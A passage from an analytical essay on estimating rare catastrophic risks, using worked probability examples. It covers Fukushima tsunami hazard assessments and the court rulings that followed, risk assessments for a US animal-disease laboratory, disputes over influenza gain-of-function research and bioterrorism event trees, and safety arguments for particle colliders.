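In July 2002 a government committee of seismologists took a different view of the same stretch. Its long-term assessment, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002), covered the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. The committee was concerned with "tsunami earthquakes", in which the fault slips unusually slowly, so people feel little shaking before a large wave arrives. One in 1896 killed 22,000 people.

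The committee counted three such earthquakes since 1600 along 800 kilometres of trench, or one every 133 years. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 20%

This was the chance of an earthquake anywhere along the trench. Each earthquake breaks about 200 kilometres of the fault, a quarter of its length, so the committee estimated that any particular stretch has one every 530 years, or a 6% chance of one in 30 years.

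Two of the three had struck off Sanriku, in the north, and one off Boso, in the south. The committee argued that the plate boundary had the same structure along its whole length, and that three examples were too few to show that such earthquakes happened only in particular places. It also warned that records of past earthquakes were inadequate and told disaster planners to keep the resulting errors in mind. In March 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its assessments from A to D. Its assessments of where the tsunami earthquakes would occur and how probable they were both received a C, or "somewhat low".

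TEPCO and the government later cited that grade as a reason for caution about the estimate. But a C meant that the probability was poorly known, so it could have been too low as easily as too high. The quiet record off Fukushima was also weak evidence. If the rate was one event every 530 years, there was a 47% chance of seeing none in 400 years. Someone who gave the committee's hypothesis even odds before learning of the 400 quiet years should have lowered its probability only to about 32%.

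A court chronicle describes a great earthquake and flood in 869, during the Jogan era. From around 1990, researchers found layers of sea sand left by the flood far inland on the Sendai plain, north of Fukushima. The 2002 committee mentioned the earthquake but left it out of its count because it thought that records from before about 1600 probably missed many events. By 2008, other researchers had used the sand to work out what sort of fault could have caused the flood. When TEPCO put their fault into its own model, it got waves of around 9 metres at the plant, which was below the reactor buildings but 5 metres above the base of the pumps.

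### Weighing a disputed hypothesis

TEPCO's engineers were meanwhile developing a probabilistic method. Annaka, Satake and colleagues noted in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach* that such methods were common for earthquakes but rare for tsunamis. Takeda, Annaka and colleagues, from TEPCO and a subsidiary, acknowledged in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006) that a tsunami could exceed the design height.

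Both papers used a logic tree. Each fork is a question on which experts disagree, such as where tsunami earthquakes can happen, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. The weights at each fork add up to one. The analyst follows every path through the tree and calculates how often waves would exceed each height if all the answers on that path were true. The calculation for each path accounts for chance variation, and the weights represent epistemic uncertainty about which answers are true. The weighted average over all paths is the mean hazard.

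The weights came from questionnaires. In a 2004 survey for the civil engineering society, the experts on average gave equal weight to the view that tsunami earthquakes could strike anywhere along the trench and the view that they were confined to the areas where they had struck before. The seismologists among them gave the first view 65%.

Suppose that, if the committee was right, a tsunami earthquake strikes off Fukushima once in 530 years and half of them send water above 10 metres at the plant. That is about once in 1,000 years. Suppose that, if the committee was wrong, only other kinds of earthquake can do it, once in 100,000 years. If w is the weight on the committee's hypothesis, the mean frequency is

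w × 1/1,000 + (1 − w) × 1/100,000

| Weight on "anywhere along the trench" | Mean frequency of water above 10 metres, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 65% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The frequencies for the two branches are invented, apart from the one-in-530 figure, but the pattern is general. It hardly matters whether the weight is 50% or 65%. The mean falls below 1 in 10,000, the American benchmark for core damage from all causes, only if an analyst gives the committee's hypothesis a weight of less than about 9%. Few people who called the assessment unproven can have meant that it was more than 90% likely to be wrong. The median hides the problem because it stays at 1 in 100,000 for any weight below one half, then jumps a hundredfold just above one half.

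The logic tree did not determine TEPCO's decision. The society's engineers published a framework for the method in *Research for Developing Precise Tsunami Evaluation Methods* (2007), but NISA did not require operators to use it. TEPCO could say that it was dealing with the committee's hypothesis in the probabilistic study, while the plant's defences still depended on a procedure that did not take the hypothesis into account.

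### What the regulator asked for

In August 2002, days after the assessment came out, NISA officials asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that such an earthquake would cause off Fukushima. TEPCO's staff argued against this for about 40 minutes, saying the hypothesis lacked firm evidence, and NISA agreed that TEPCO could consider it in the probabilistic study instead. The calculation would not have committed anyone to building anything, but without it neither NISA nor TEPCO knew how large the tsunami could be.

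In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its reactor safety guidelines to require that plants withstand even very rare tsunamis that could reasonably be expected during a plant's lifetime. NISA told operators to check existing plants against the new guidelines, but it set no firm deadline and let them submit interim reports on earthquake shaking first. TEPCO's interim report of March 2008 did not cover tsunamis, and its final report was still unfinished three years later.

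That same spring, while preparing the final report, TEPCO had a subsidiary simulate the tsunami that a fault like the 1896 earthquake's would cause if it lay off Fukushima. The highest water in the simulation, 15.7 metres, was at the southern end of the site. TEPCO's staff estimated that a sea wall would take about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) recounts how this decision became central to the later lawsuits.

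Asking for a second opinion on a C-grade hypothesis was defensible, but the society was not due to finish until about 2012, and TEPCO did nothing to protect the plant in the meantime. At Tokai, about 110 kilometres down the coast, another company raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after the local government published a new tsunami forecast. The 2011 wave there reached 5.4 metres. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators but kept the other two.

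NISA heard the Jogan evidence at a public review meeting in June 2009, where the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO had left the 869 earthquake out of its report. NISA put the matter off until the final report. Its staff later asked for TEPCO's Jogan calculation and saw its figure of about 9 metres, but did not order any work. TEPCO told the agency about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

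### How the courts judged the estimate

The courts were deciding different questions. Evacuees who sued the state had to show that it broke the law by not ordering protective measures. Shareholders had to show that executives failed in their duty to the company, and prosecutors had to show that executives were criminally negligent. Japanese nuclear law requires TEPCO to compensate evacuees even if it was not at fault, so its payments do not show whether it should have acted.

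| Ruling | Was the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 2019, criminal | No | Three executives acquitted |
| Tokyo High Court, January 2021, state | No | State not liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022, state | Majority did not decide; dissent said yes | State not liable, by 3 to 1 |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022, shareholders | Yes | Four executives to pay ¥13.3 trillion |
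| Osaka High Court, December 2024, state | Enough to foresee the wave, but action would probably have failed | State not liable |
| Supreme Court, March 2025, criminal | No | Acquittals final |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025, shareholders | No | Award overturned |

Before the Supreme Court ruled, three high court decisions had gone against the state and one had gone for it, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. In the decision for the state, according to Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021), the judges reasoned that the assessment conflicted with the civil engineers' method of the same year, so the state could not have foreseen the tsunami from it. The engineers' method contained no tsunami earthquake off Fukushima because none was on record, but the seismologists' argument was that the record was too short to rely on.

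In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan held, without resolving the dispute, that even if the state had ordered TEPCO to prepare for the tsunami in the assessment, the same accident or a similar one would probably have happened. The assessment implied an earthquake of magnitude 8.2, JAIF noted, but the real one measured 9.1 and released over 20 times as much energy. The calculated wave was highest at the south of the site, so a wall designed for it might not have kept out the real one, which also came over the eastern side.

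Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, points out that he accepted the assessment as a basis for protecting the plant, a question the majority avoided deciding. Zenroren (2022), a trade union federation, quoted his view that the accident would very likely have been averted if NISA and TEPCO had seriously considered the matter and followed the law. Whether the accident could have been averted depends largely on which precautions are considered. In *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*, Fukutake, a lawyer for some of the evacuees, objected that the majority had considered only a sea wall. Watertight doors around the generators and switchboards protect against water from any direction.

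Four weeks later the Tokyo District Court ruled for TEPCO's shareholders. According to the Asahi Shimbun, the court found that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, and that a nuclear operator must guard against even a remote possibility of an accident. It also found that the executives could have prevented the disaster if they had taken the science more seriously (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*).

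The Tokyo High Court reversed that verdict on 6 June 2025, holding that executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). Criminal trial judges had acquitted three executives in 2019, also finding that they could not have foreseen so large a tsunami (Daily Herald, 2022). The judges believed the necessary precaution was to shut the plant down, and did not think the assessment was reliable enough to require that. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025.

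Some judges took a middle position. In one ruling published by MEXT (2026), Japan's science ministry, the court accepted that the assessment had some scientific basis and that calculating a tsunami from it was reasonable, but called the danger foreseeable only to a low and abstract degree. In another, summarised by MEXT, the court added that the state had wide discretion over which precautions to require. The Osaka High Court went further and held that a wave of about 15.7 metres was predictable, according to Jiji Press' *国の賠償責任認めず 原発避難訴訟、一審判決を変更* (2024), but it also found that the sea would probably have flooded the site even if the state had acted.

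That reasoning has prevailed since. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed evacuees' appeals in nine more lawsuits, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court rejected a claim against the state on the grounds that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). On 28 October the Tokyo District Court also cleared the state and ordered TEPCO to pay 212 people about ¥63 million, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

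### Hindsight

The executives' defenders have a serious case. The match between the 15.7 metres calculated in 2008 and the flood on the site, which reached as high as 15.5 metres, was partly a coincidence, because the committee had predicted neither the size nor the type of the earthquake. People also remember the warning that preceded a disaster and forget the many that came to nothing. A regulator that acted on every disputed hypothesis would close safe plants, which has drawbacks too.

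In November 2011, after the earthquake, the government panel raised its official 30-year probability only from 20% to 30%, The Japan Times (2011) reported. Counting the 2011 earthquake as a fourth event in about 400 years gives 26%, which accounts for most of the increase. The 2002 committee had been roughly right about how often large tsunamis came, but it had underestimated how large an earthquake the trench could produce. Giving its hypothesis more weight would not have corrected that error, because no position in the debate included a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA in 2012, later recalculated the hazard off Fukushima as it would have stood just before the disaster. Its new model of tsunami sources gave higher frequencies than the conventional one.

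The defence is weaker for cheap precautions. Evidence too thin to justify closing a plant may still justify watertight doors or a spare generator on the hill behind it, and these would have helped even against earthquakes that nobody had imagined. The Supreme Court had to decide whether an order would have prevented this particular accident, whereas a regulator in 2008 had to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost on what was then known. A precaution can be worth its cost even if it later fails. On the committee's figures, the chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima was about 7% over 40 years. Even at half that probability, NISA had good reason to demand protection while the engineers studied the question.

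### Rules for short records

The NRA's rules of July 2013 apply to old plants as well as new ones. An operator must define a "standard tsunami" for its site from several kinds of source, including earthquakes, landslides and volcanoes. It must look for sand deposits as well as written records, and it may not treat the largest past tsunami as the limit. It must also consider great earthquakes that have struck similar plate boundaries elsewhere. The main defence is still deterministic, and operators calculate the frequency of larger waves only for reference. Logic trees now include giant earthquakes in places with no record of one. For defence in depth, plants must also have watertight doors and mobile power supplies behind the sea wall.

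Before 2011, missing evidence about the sea floor off Fukushima had counted in the operator's favour. The NRA has since shifted the burden of proof to the operator for faults under a reactor. A fault counts as active if it may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. If the rocks of that age are missing or unclear, the operator must look back as far as 400,000 years. The NRA's first refusal under the new rules came in November 2024, when it did not let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

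The operator still collects and analyses most of the evidence. In September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart its Hamaoka plant after data misconduct, according to J-CAST News' *浜岡原発のデータ不正に12億円の料金過大徴収 中部電力「不祥事まみれ」でも揺るがない経営、賃上げも続く* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) reported that the misconduct was tampering with earthquake data.

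## Laboratory escape and bioterrorism: official estimates that reviewers rejected

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) calculated the risk of an accident at a planned animal disease laboratory and the risk of bioterrorist attacks, but the National Research Council advised against relying on either result. Scientists have since also argued over whether laboratory work on influenza could start a pandemic, and their estimates differ by a factor of millions. These risks are harder to estimate than the risk of a pump failing, which engineers can count, because few laboratories count their workers' mistakes and terrorists choose what to attack.

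### A laboratory in cattle country

For decades the United States studied foot-and-mouth disease on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. The virus rarely affects people but spreads very quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site for a replacement laboratory, the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility. About 9.5% of American cattle live within 200 miles of the site. Congress withheld the construction money until DHS had assessed the risk of an escape and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

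DHS finished the assessment in 2010 and called the risk "extremely low" compared with the risk that the virus would reach the country some other way. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) pointed out that DHS had never estimated that other risk. DHS had also not added up its own figures over the laboratory's 50-year life. Those figures implied a nearly 70% chance, or about 2.4% a year, of an escape that caused an infection outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

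The council thought the true risk could be even higher. The analysts had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which would put far more virus into the air than they had assumed. They had also left out the veterinary clinics next door, where sick animals come and go. The council also worried that the designers had omitted backup air filters to save money.

Congress ordered a second assessment and a second review. In February 2012, before the laboratory existed, DHS put the chance of an escape over 50 years at 0.11%. The estimated annual risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in less than two years.

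| | 2010 assessment | 2012 update |
|---|---|---|
| Design plans | 15% complete | 65% complete |
| Chance of an escape over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Chance per year | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
| Chance per year from daily work alone | 1 in 42 | About 1 in 1 million |

The last row follows from DHS's 2012 finding that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely than daily operations to cause a release. The estimated risk from daily operations, which had accounted for all of the 70%, had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 20,000.

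### Where the reduction came from

Better plans explain some of the change in the estimate. In 2010, DHS had a design that was only 15% complete. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) judged the later plans sound, but it found that the analysts had not clearly included the design changes in their calculations. For example, they had left out the strengthening against tornadoes.

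A new rule about respirators also lowered the estimate. In 2010, about half of the 70% risk came from workers breathing in the virus and carrying it out. The 2012 analysts assumed that everyone handling infected animals would wear a respirator, and that respirators would fail 2.5% of the time. The National Research Council doubted that the laboratory needed such a rule, since laboratories elsewhere had decided against it. It also objected to the failure rate, which DHS had taken from a study of people in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and then lowered. The council's review gives the study's rate as about 25% in one passage and 75% in another, so DHS's figure was too low by a factor of at least ten. But respirators cannot account for most of the change, because even if they had eliminated that half of the risk, the other half would have left a chance of at least 35%.

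The rest came mainly from assumptions about people and how failures combine. The analysts assumed, in at least one type of accident, that the Kansas staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories, and they gave little justification. They also underestimated how much virus some accidents could release, in one case by a factor of at least 100. Because the analysts multiplied these assumptions together, three inputs that were each ten times too low would make the result a thousand times too low, which is nearly the whole difference between the two assessments.

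The National Research Council also found that DHS had treated all events as independent. As with a reactor's emergency pumps, that assumption can make a joint failure look far rarer than it is, because a single cause, such as a staff shortage, can lead several people to make mistakes at once.

The analysts also made a mistake in averaging. For uncertain inputs, they calculated results at the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile, and weighted them 5%, 90% and 5%. The council called this inconsistent with the mathematics of probability. For a log-normal distribution whose 95th percentile is 30 times its median, DHS's weights give an average of 2.4 times the median, but the true mean is 8.5 times the median.

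Some errors overstated the risk. The analysts used a measure of earthquake shaking that suits taller buildings, which made damaging earthquakes look perhaps 20 times too frequent, and they ignored how strong the building would be. Correcting these errors would have lowered a total that was already very small. The council thought DHS had overstated the natural hazards and understated the human ones. DHS had therefore probably got the ranking of dangers wrong as well as the total, and a wrong ranking leads to spending on the wrong safeguards.

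### What the laboratory's record can show

The council noted that there were too few comparable laboratories to check the estimates against. Its first review, the National Academies' *Consideration of Site-Specific Risk and Mitigation Factors*, compared the plan with the two closest matches. The Australian laboratory at Geelong was not allowed to work on foot-and-mouth disease. The Canadian laboratory in Winnipeg was allowed to, but it seldom had more than eight infected animals at a time, and the nearest farm animals were at least 8 kilometres away.

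Even so, thin data can rule out some claims. In 2007 the virus leaked from a damaged drain at the Pirbright laboratories in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. If 50 such laboratories had each run for 50 years, DHS's rate of 1 in 46,000 per year would imply only a 5% chance of even one escape among all of them. The Kansas building is newer and its designers knew about Pirbright, so it may well be safer. But a claim that it is hundreds of times safer needs evidence, and the council found very little. It concluded that the 2012 assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risk.

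The government built the laboratory anyway. Reviewers had agreed both times that the country needed one, and Congress had required DHS only to obtain a review, not to meet a risk threshold. The 2012 reviewers had warned that the results would hold only if DHS built and ran the laboratory as the analysts had assumed. In July 2026 an inspector general reported that the laboratories for the most dangerous diseases were still not working three years after the opening ceremony, according to KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational*. Inspectors had found rooms that did not seal properly and an unreliable air supply. The checks exposed these faults before dangerous work began, but there has not yet been a year of real operation to test either assessment against.

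### From four infections to a pandemic

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which natural strains might become dangerous to people. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. This may have happened in 1977, when a flu virus that closely resembled strains from the 1950s spread around the world. It probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has proved which, and one uncertain case is not enough to estimate how often laboratory escapes start pandemics.

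Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security, estimated the risk in 2014 by splitting it into two steps. For the first, they used American records of infections in high-containment laboratories, which showed four in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the second, they used models of how epidemics start, which gave a chance of 5% to 60% that one infected worker would set off a widespread outbreak. Multiplying the two gives

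0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of a pandemic would be between about 1% and 10%. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought a pandemic could kill anywhere from 2 million to 1.4 billion people, so at the top of both ranges the expected toll is 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory operates.

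The method is transparent, and a critic can replace any number in it. Its weakest point is the surrogate data. Four infections are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.5% a year, and none of the four involved influenza. Laboratories that study the most dangerous flu strains may be more careful than the average laboratory in the records, but the records include only infections that somebody noticed and reported. Lipsitch and Inglesby also checked a second set of records, from the government's own infectious-disease laboratories, which showed about one infection per 100 full-time workers a year.

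Fouchier replied in 2015 that these averages did not describe his laboratory. He adjusted the infection rate for its sealed cabinets, trained and vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine rules, and concluded that a pandemic would start less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. That rate is 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

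Fouchier was right that a surrogate needs adjusting, and Feynman also adjusted the record of older rockets to judge the Shuttle. But Feynman's adjustments were each a factor of two, while Fouchier's multiplied up to millions, with little data behind any of them. The precautions also depend on each other, since a worker who does not notice an exposure will neither take the drugs nor go into quarantine. Sealed cabinets also do not prevent mistakes like those of 2014, when American government scientists twice sent colleagues samples they wrongly believed were safe. One contained live anthrax and the other a dangerous flu virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is rough and could be ten times too high or too low, but it is much more credible than a figure that allows for almost no human error.

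### Why Gryphon compared strains instead

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of these experiments and asked for a formal study of their risks and benefits. The contractor, Gryphon Scientific, published a draft in 2015 and a final version in 2016. Its analysts had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate absolute risk reliably. They concentrated instead on relative risk, or how much more dangerous a modified virus would be than the natural strain that laboratories already handled.

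A simplified version of the calculation shows the advantage. The expected deaths per year from work on a strain are

a × e × s × d

where a is the number of accidents per year, e is the chance that an accident infects somebody, s is the chance that the infection spreads widely and d is the number of deaths if it does. If the same staff handle both strains in the same laboratory, a and e are the same for both and cancel out of the ratio. Suppose that a modification raises s from 5% to 20% and doubles d. The modified strain is then eight times as dangerous, whether accidents happen every year or every thousand years.

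This comparison made sensible use of the existing evidence and helped Gryphon identify which experiments deserved attention. Many experiments added little to the risk of work already under way. But a regulator also needs to know the absolute risk, because an eightfold increase may be acceptable when the original risk is one in a billion but not when it is one in a thousand. The comparison also assumes that the risk from the natural strain is acceptable, although nobody had measured that risk. Gryphon's analysts therefore recommended research into how often people in laboratories make mistakes.

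### The 2026 policy

American policy now restricts some research without needing the missing accident rate. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a policy dated 20 July 2026 that bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition covers work with any biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of several listed outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, if the work could have significant negative consequences for society. The ban is a deterministic requirement in that a funding agency applies it by judging what the experiment could produce, without needing to know how often viruses escape.

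The government can still pay for research that might meet the definition, after a risk-benefit analysis, a plan to reduce the risk and a review by an independent body. The reviewers will have to weigh the chance of an escape, and they still have only the figures that Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier disputed.

Earlier federal rules relied mainly on lists of dangerous agents. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of risky virus research, welcomed the new policy's case-by-case review of grey areas because no list can cover everything biologists may do. He also noted that the policy makes the scientist who leads the project responsible. That scientist knows the work best but also wants it to go ahead.

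Other scientists are less happy, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. Their worry is reasonable, because "substantial risk" gives a reviewer no more guidance than "likely" gave Morgan's EPA advisers. Federal agencies had up to 120 days to explain how they would apply the policy.

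### An event tree for terrorists

Unlike the risk of laboratory accidents, the risk of bioterrorism depends on what attackers intend. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, a presidential directive required DHS to assess the risk of biological attacks regularly. DHS had very few past attacks to study, and most of what governments knew about terrorists' plans was secret, incomplete or out of date.

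DHS issued its first assessment within government in 2006. It covered 28 biological agents and used a 17-step event tree, much like the trees for reactors. Some steps were technical, such as whether an attack would succeed, while others were the terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use and what to attack. DHS asked experts, many of them from the intelligence agencies, for the probability of each choice. It then multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the results with estimates of deaths and damage.

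The National Research Council reviewed the method in 2008, in a report subtitled *A Call for Change*, and advised DHS not to use the assessment in its existing form. Its committee found the model too complicated, poorly documented and hard to check. DHS had also rescaled the results to show only each agent's share of the total risk. As with Gryphon's ratios, officials could compare the dangers but could not tell whether any was large enough to justify the cost of a defence.

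The committee's main objection was that DHS entered fixed probabilities for the terrorists' choices at the start of its analysis. A terrorist who learns that one target has guards can choose another, whereas a valve does not fail more often because engineers have strengthened the one beside it. The probability of an attack on each target therefore depends on how the government defends all of them. The committee wanted analysts to work out the terrorists' choices from their goals, resources and knowledge.

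### Two targets

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a group attacks one of two targets, A or B. Without any defence, an attack on either has a 60% chance of success. A successful attack would kill 1,000 people at A or 800 at B, so the expected deaths per attack are 600 at A and 480 at B. Experts judge that the group has an 80% chance of choosing A and a 20% chance of choosing B.

The government can afford one of two plans. It can spend everything on A, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%, or it can divide the money, which cuts the chance to 35% at both targets. An analyst who keeps the experts' 80% and 20% calculates the expected deaths per year with all the money on A as

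0.1 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 480) = 17.6

But if the group sees the defences and attacks where it expects to kill the most people, it will now attack B, and the expected deaths are 0.1 × 480 = 48.

| Defence | Expected deaths per year, fixed probabilities | Expected deaths per year, attacker who reacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 60 |
| Everything on A | 17.6 | 48 |
| Divided between A and B | 33.6 | 35 |

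Putting all the money on A looks nearly twice as good as dividing it if the probabilities are fixed, but it is the worse plan against an attacker who reacts. Checking the estimate against the past would not have revealed the problem, because the estimate for the undefended targets was almost right in both cases. The error appears only when officials use the estimate for its intended purpose of choosing a defence.

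### The defence of probabilities, and the reply

Barry Ezell and colleagues, one of whom worked at DHS, defended probabilistic methods in 2010. They argued that a probability of attack describes what the defender believes, and that the defender is uncertain about what terrorists will do. Analysts can ask experts for new probabilities whenever the defences or the intelligence change. Game theory, the usual alternative, also has weaknesses, because it requires assumptions about what the attackers want, what they know and how carefully they calculate. Terrorists may attack a well-guarded target for its symbolic value, or because they planned the attack years earlier. Ezell and colleagues thought no single method would be enough and that DHS should use several.

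Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, who had both served on the council's committee, replied in 2011 that the experts' probabilities reflect what the defender knows, but attackers act on their own information. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time at one of two sites and 10% at the other, and the defender cannot tell which is which. The defender's best estimate for either site is 50%, but an attacker who has visited both will choose the weaker one and succeed 90% of the time. They also warned that an assessment can be self-defeating. If officials move guards according to a ranking of targets, attackers can infer the ranking from where the guards are and strike a target lower on the list.

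In the two-target example, analysts can give a probability to the group's reaction instead of treating its choice as fixed. Spending everything on A is better if there is no chance that the group will react, and dividing the money is better if it is certain to react. The two plans are equally good when the chance is about 55%, so an official who thinks that terrorists usually watch their targets before attacking should divide the money, even without knowing the exact chance. Ezell and colleagues were right that probability can express this kind of uncertainty. But the probability has to change with each defence under consideration, and DHS's 2006 event tree could not calculate that change.

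Reasoning about how the group would choose between A and B cannot provide the 10% chance that it attacks at all. Strong defences might lower that chance by deterring the group, or a new technology such as AI might raise it. DHS continued to produce these assessments after the review. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS still lacked specific guidance on how its officials should use them.

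## Particle colliders: a catastrophe with no history at all

Lipsitch and Inglesby could start from data on four infected laboratory workers, but the physicists who assessed particle colliders had no comparable data, because no part of the accident they were asked about had ever happened. Colliders drive beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. People raised the same fear in 2008 about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

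Physicists replied that theory ruled out a disaster, and that the Moon and stars had survived billions of years of similar collisions. Their main critics, who did not claim that the danger was large, asked how small it had to be and how far anyone could trust the argument that it was small.

### Strangelets and the Moon

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, traces the alarm to an attempt to calm people. Replying to a letter in Scientific American, the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that RHIC could not credibly make black holes but might make "strangelets", which would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, then capture electrons until its charge was negative again and absorb another nucleus. It might continue until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called such a disaster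 "not plausible", but the press took up the idea.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that a disaster would require four unlikely things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to come to rest, those lumps would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to produce one. Producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace, because the collisions are far too hot. In one model, a suitable strangelet would form about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions, and RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

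The reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. But a strangelet made on the Moon would move at high speed and probably break up when it hit another nucleus, whereas one made in RHIC's head-on collisions could be almost at rest. If strangelets formed only in that way, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

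Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, then destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. But this argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that decayed after a millionth of a second would be gone long before a star formed, yet could still start absorbing matter at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues thought such assumptions contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

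| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on disaster in ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron collisions at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No bound | Everyone |
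| Stars, from the supernova rate | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

### How small is small enough?

The last column follows Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, who multiplied the bounds by a world population of 6 billion in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He objected that the reviewers had called their bounds reassuring without comparing them with any stated standard of acceptable risk. Jaffe's group had written in their first draft that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent complained, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at their bound of 1 in 500 million per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

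Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a risk with the same expected toll should not count as negligible. He took his standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the chance of killing a handful of people below about 1 in a million a year. A regulator applying the same standard to a risk to 6 billion people would need a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about 10⁻²² if it also counted future generations.

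Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of a giant asteroid strike, which might wipe out humanity about once in a billion years. Kent answered that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He partly accepted the objection that he had left out the benefits of the research, which might one day save many lives.

These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk may well be zero. Jaffe's group also relied mainly on theory. Kent's criticism therefore refutes the claim that the survival of the Moon and stars was reassuring enough by itself, but it does not show that RHIC was dangerous. The bounds from the Moon assume that one disaster there would be expected, which would still have given the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. The usual 95% bound for zero events would be about three times higher, and so more cautious.

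### Survivors see only survival

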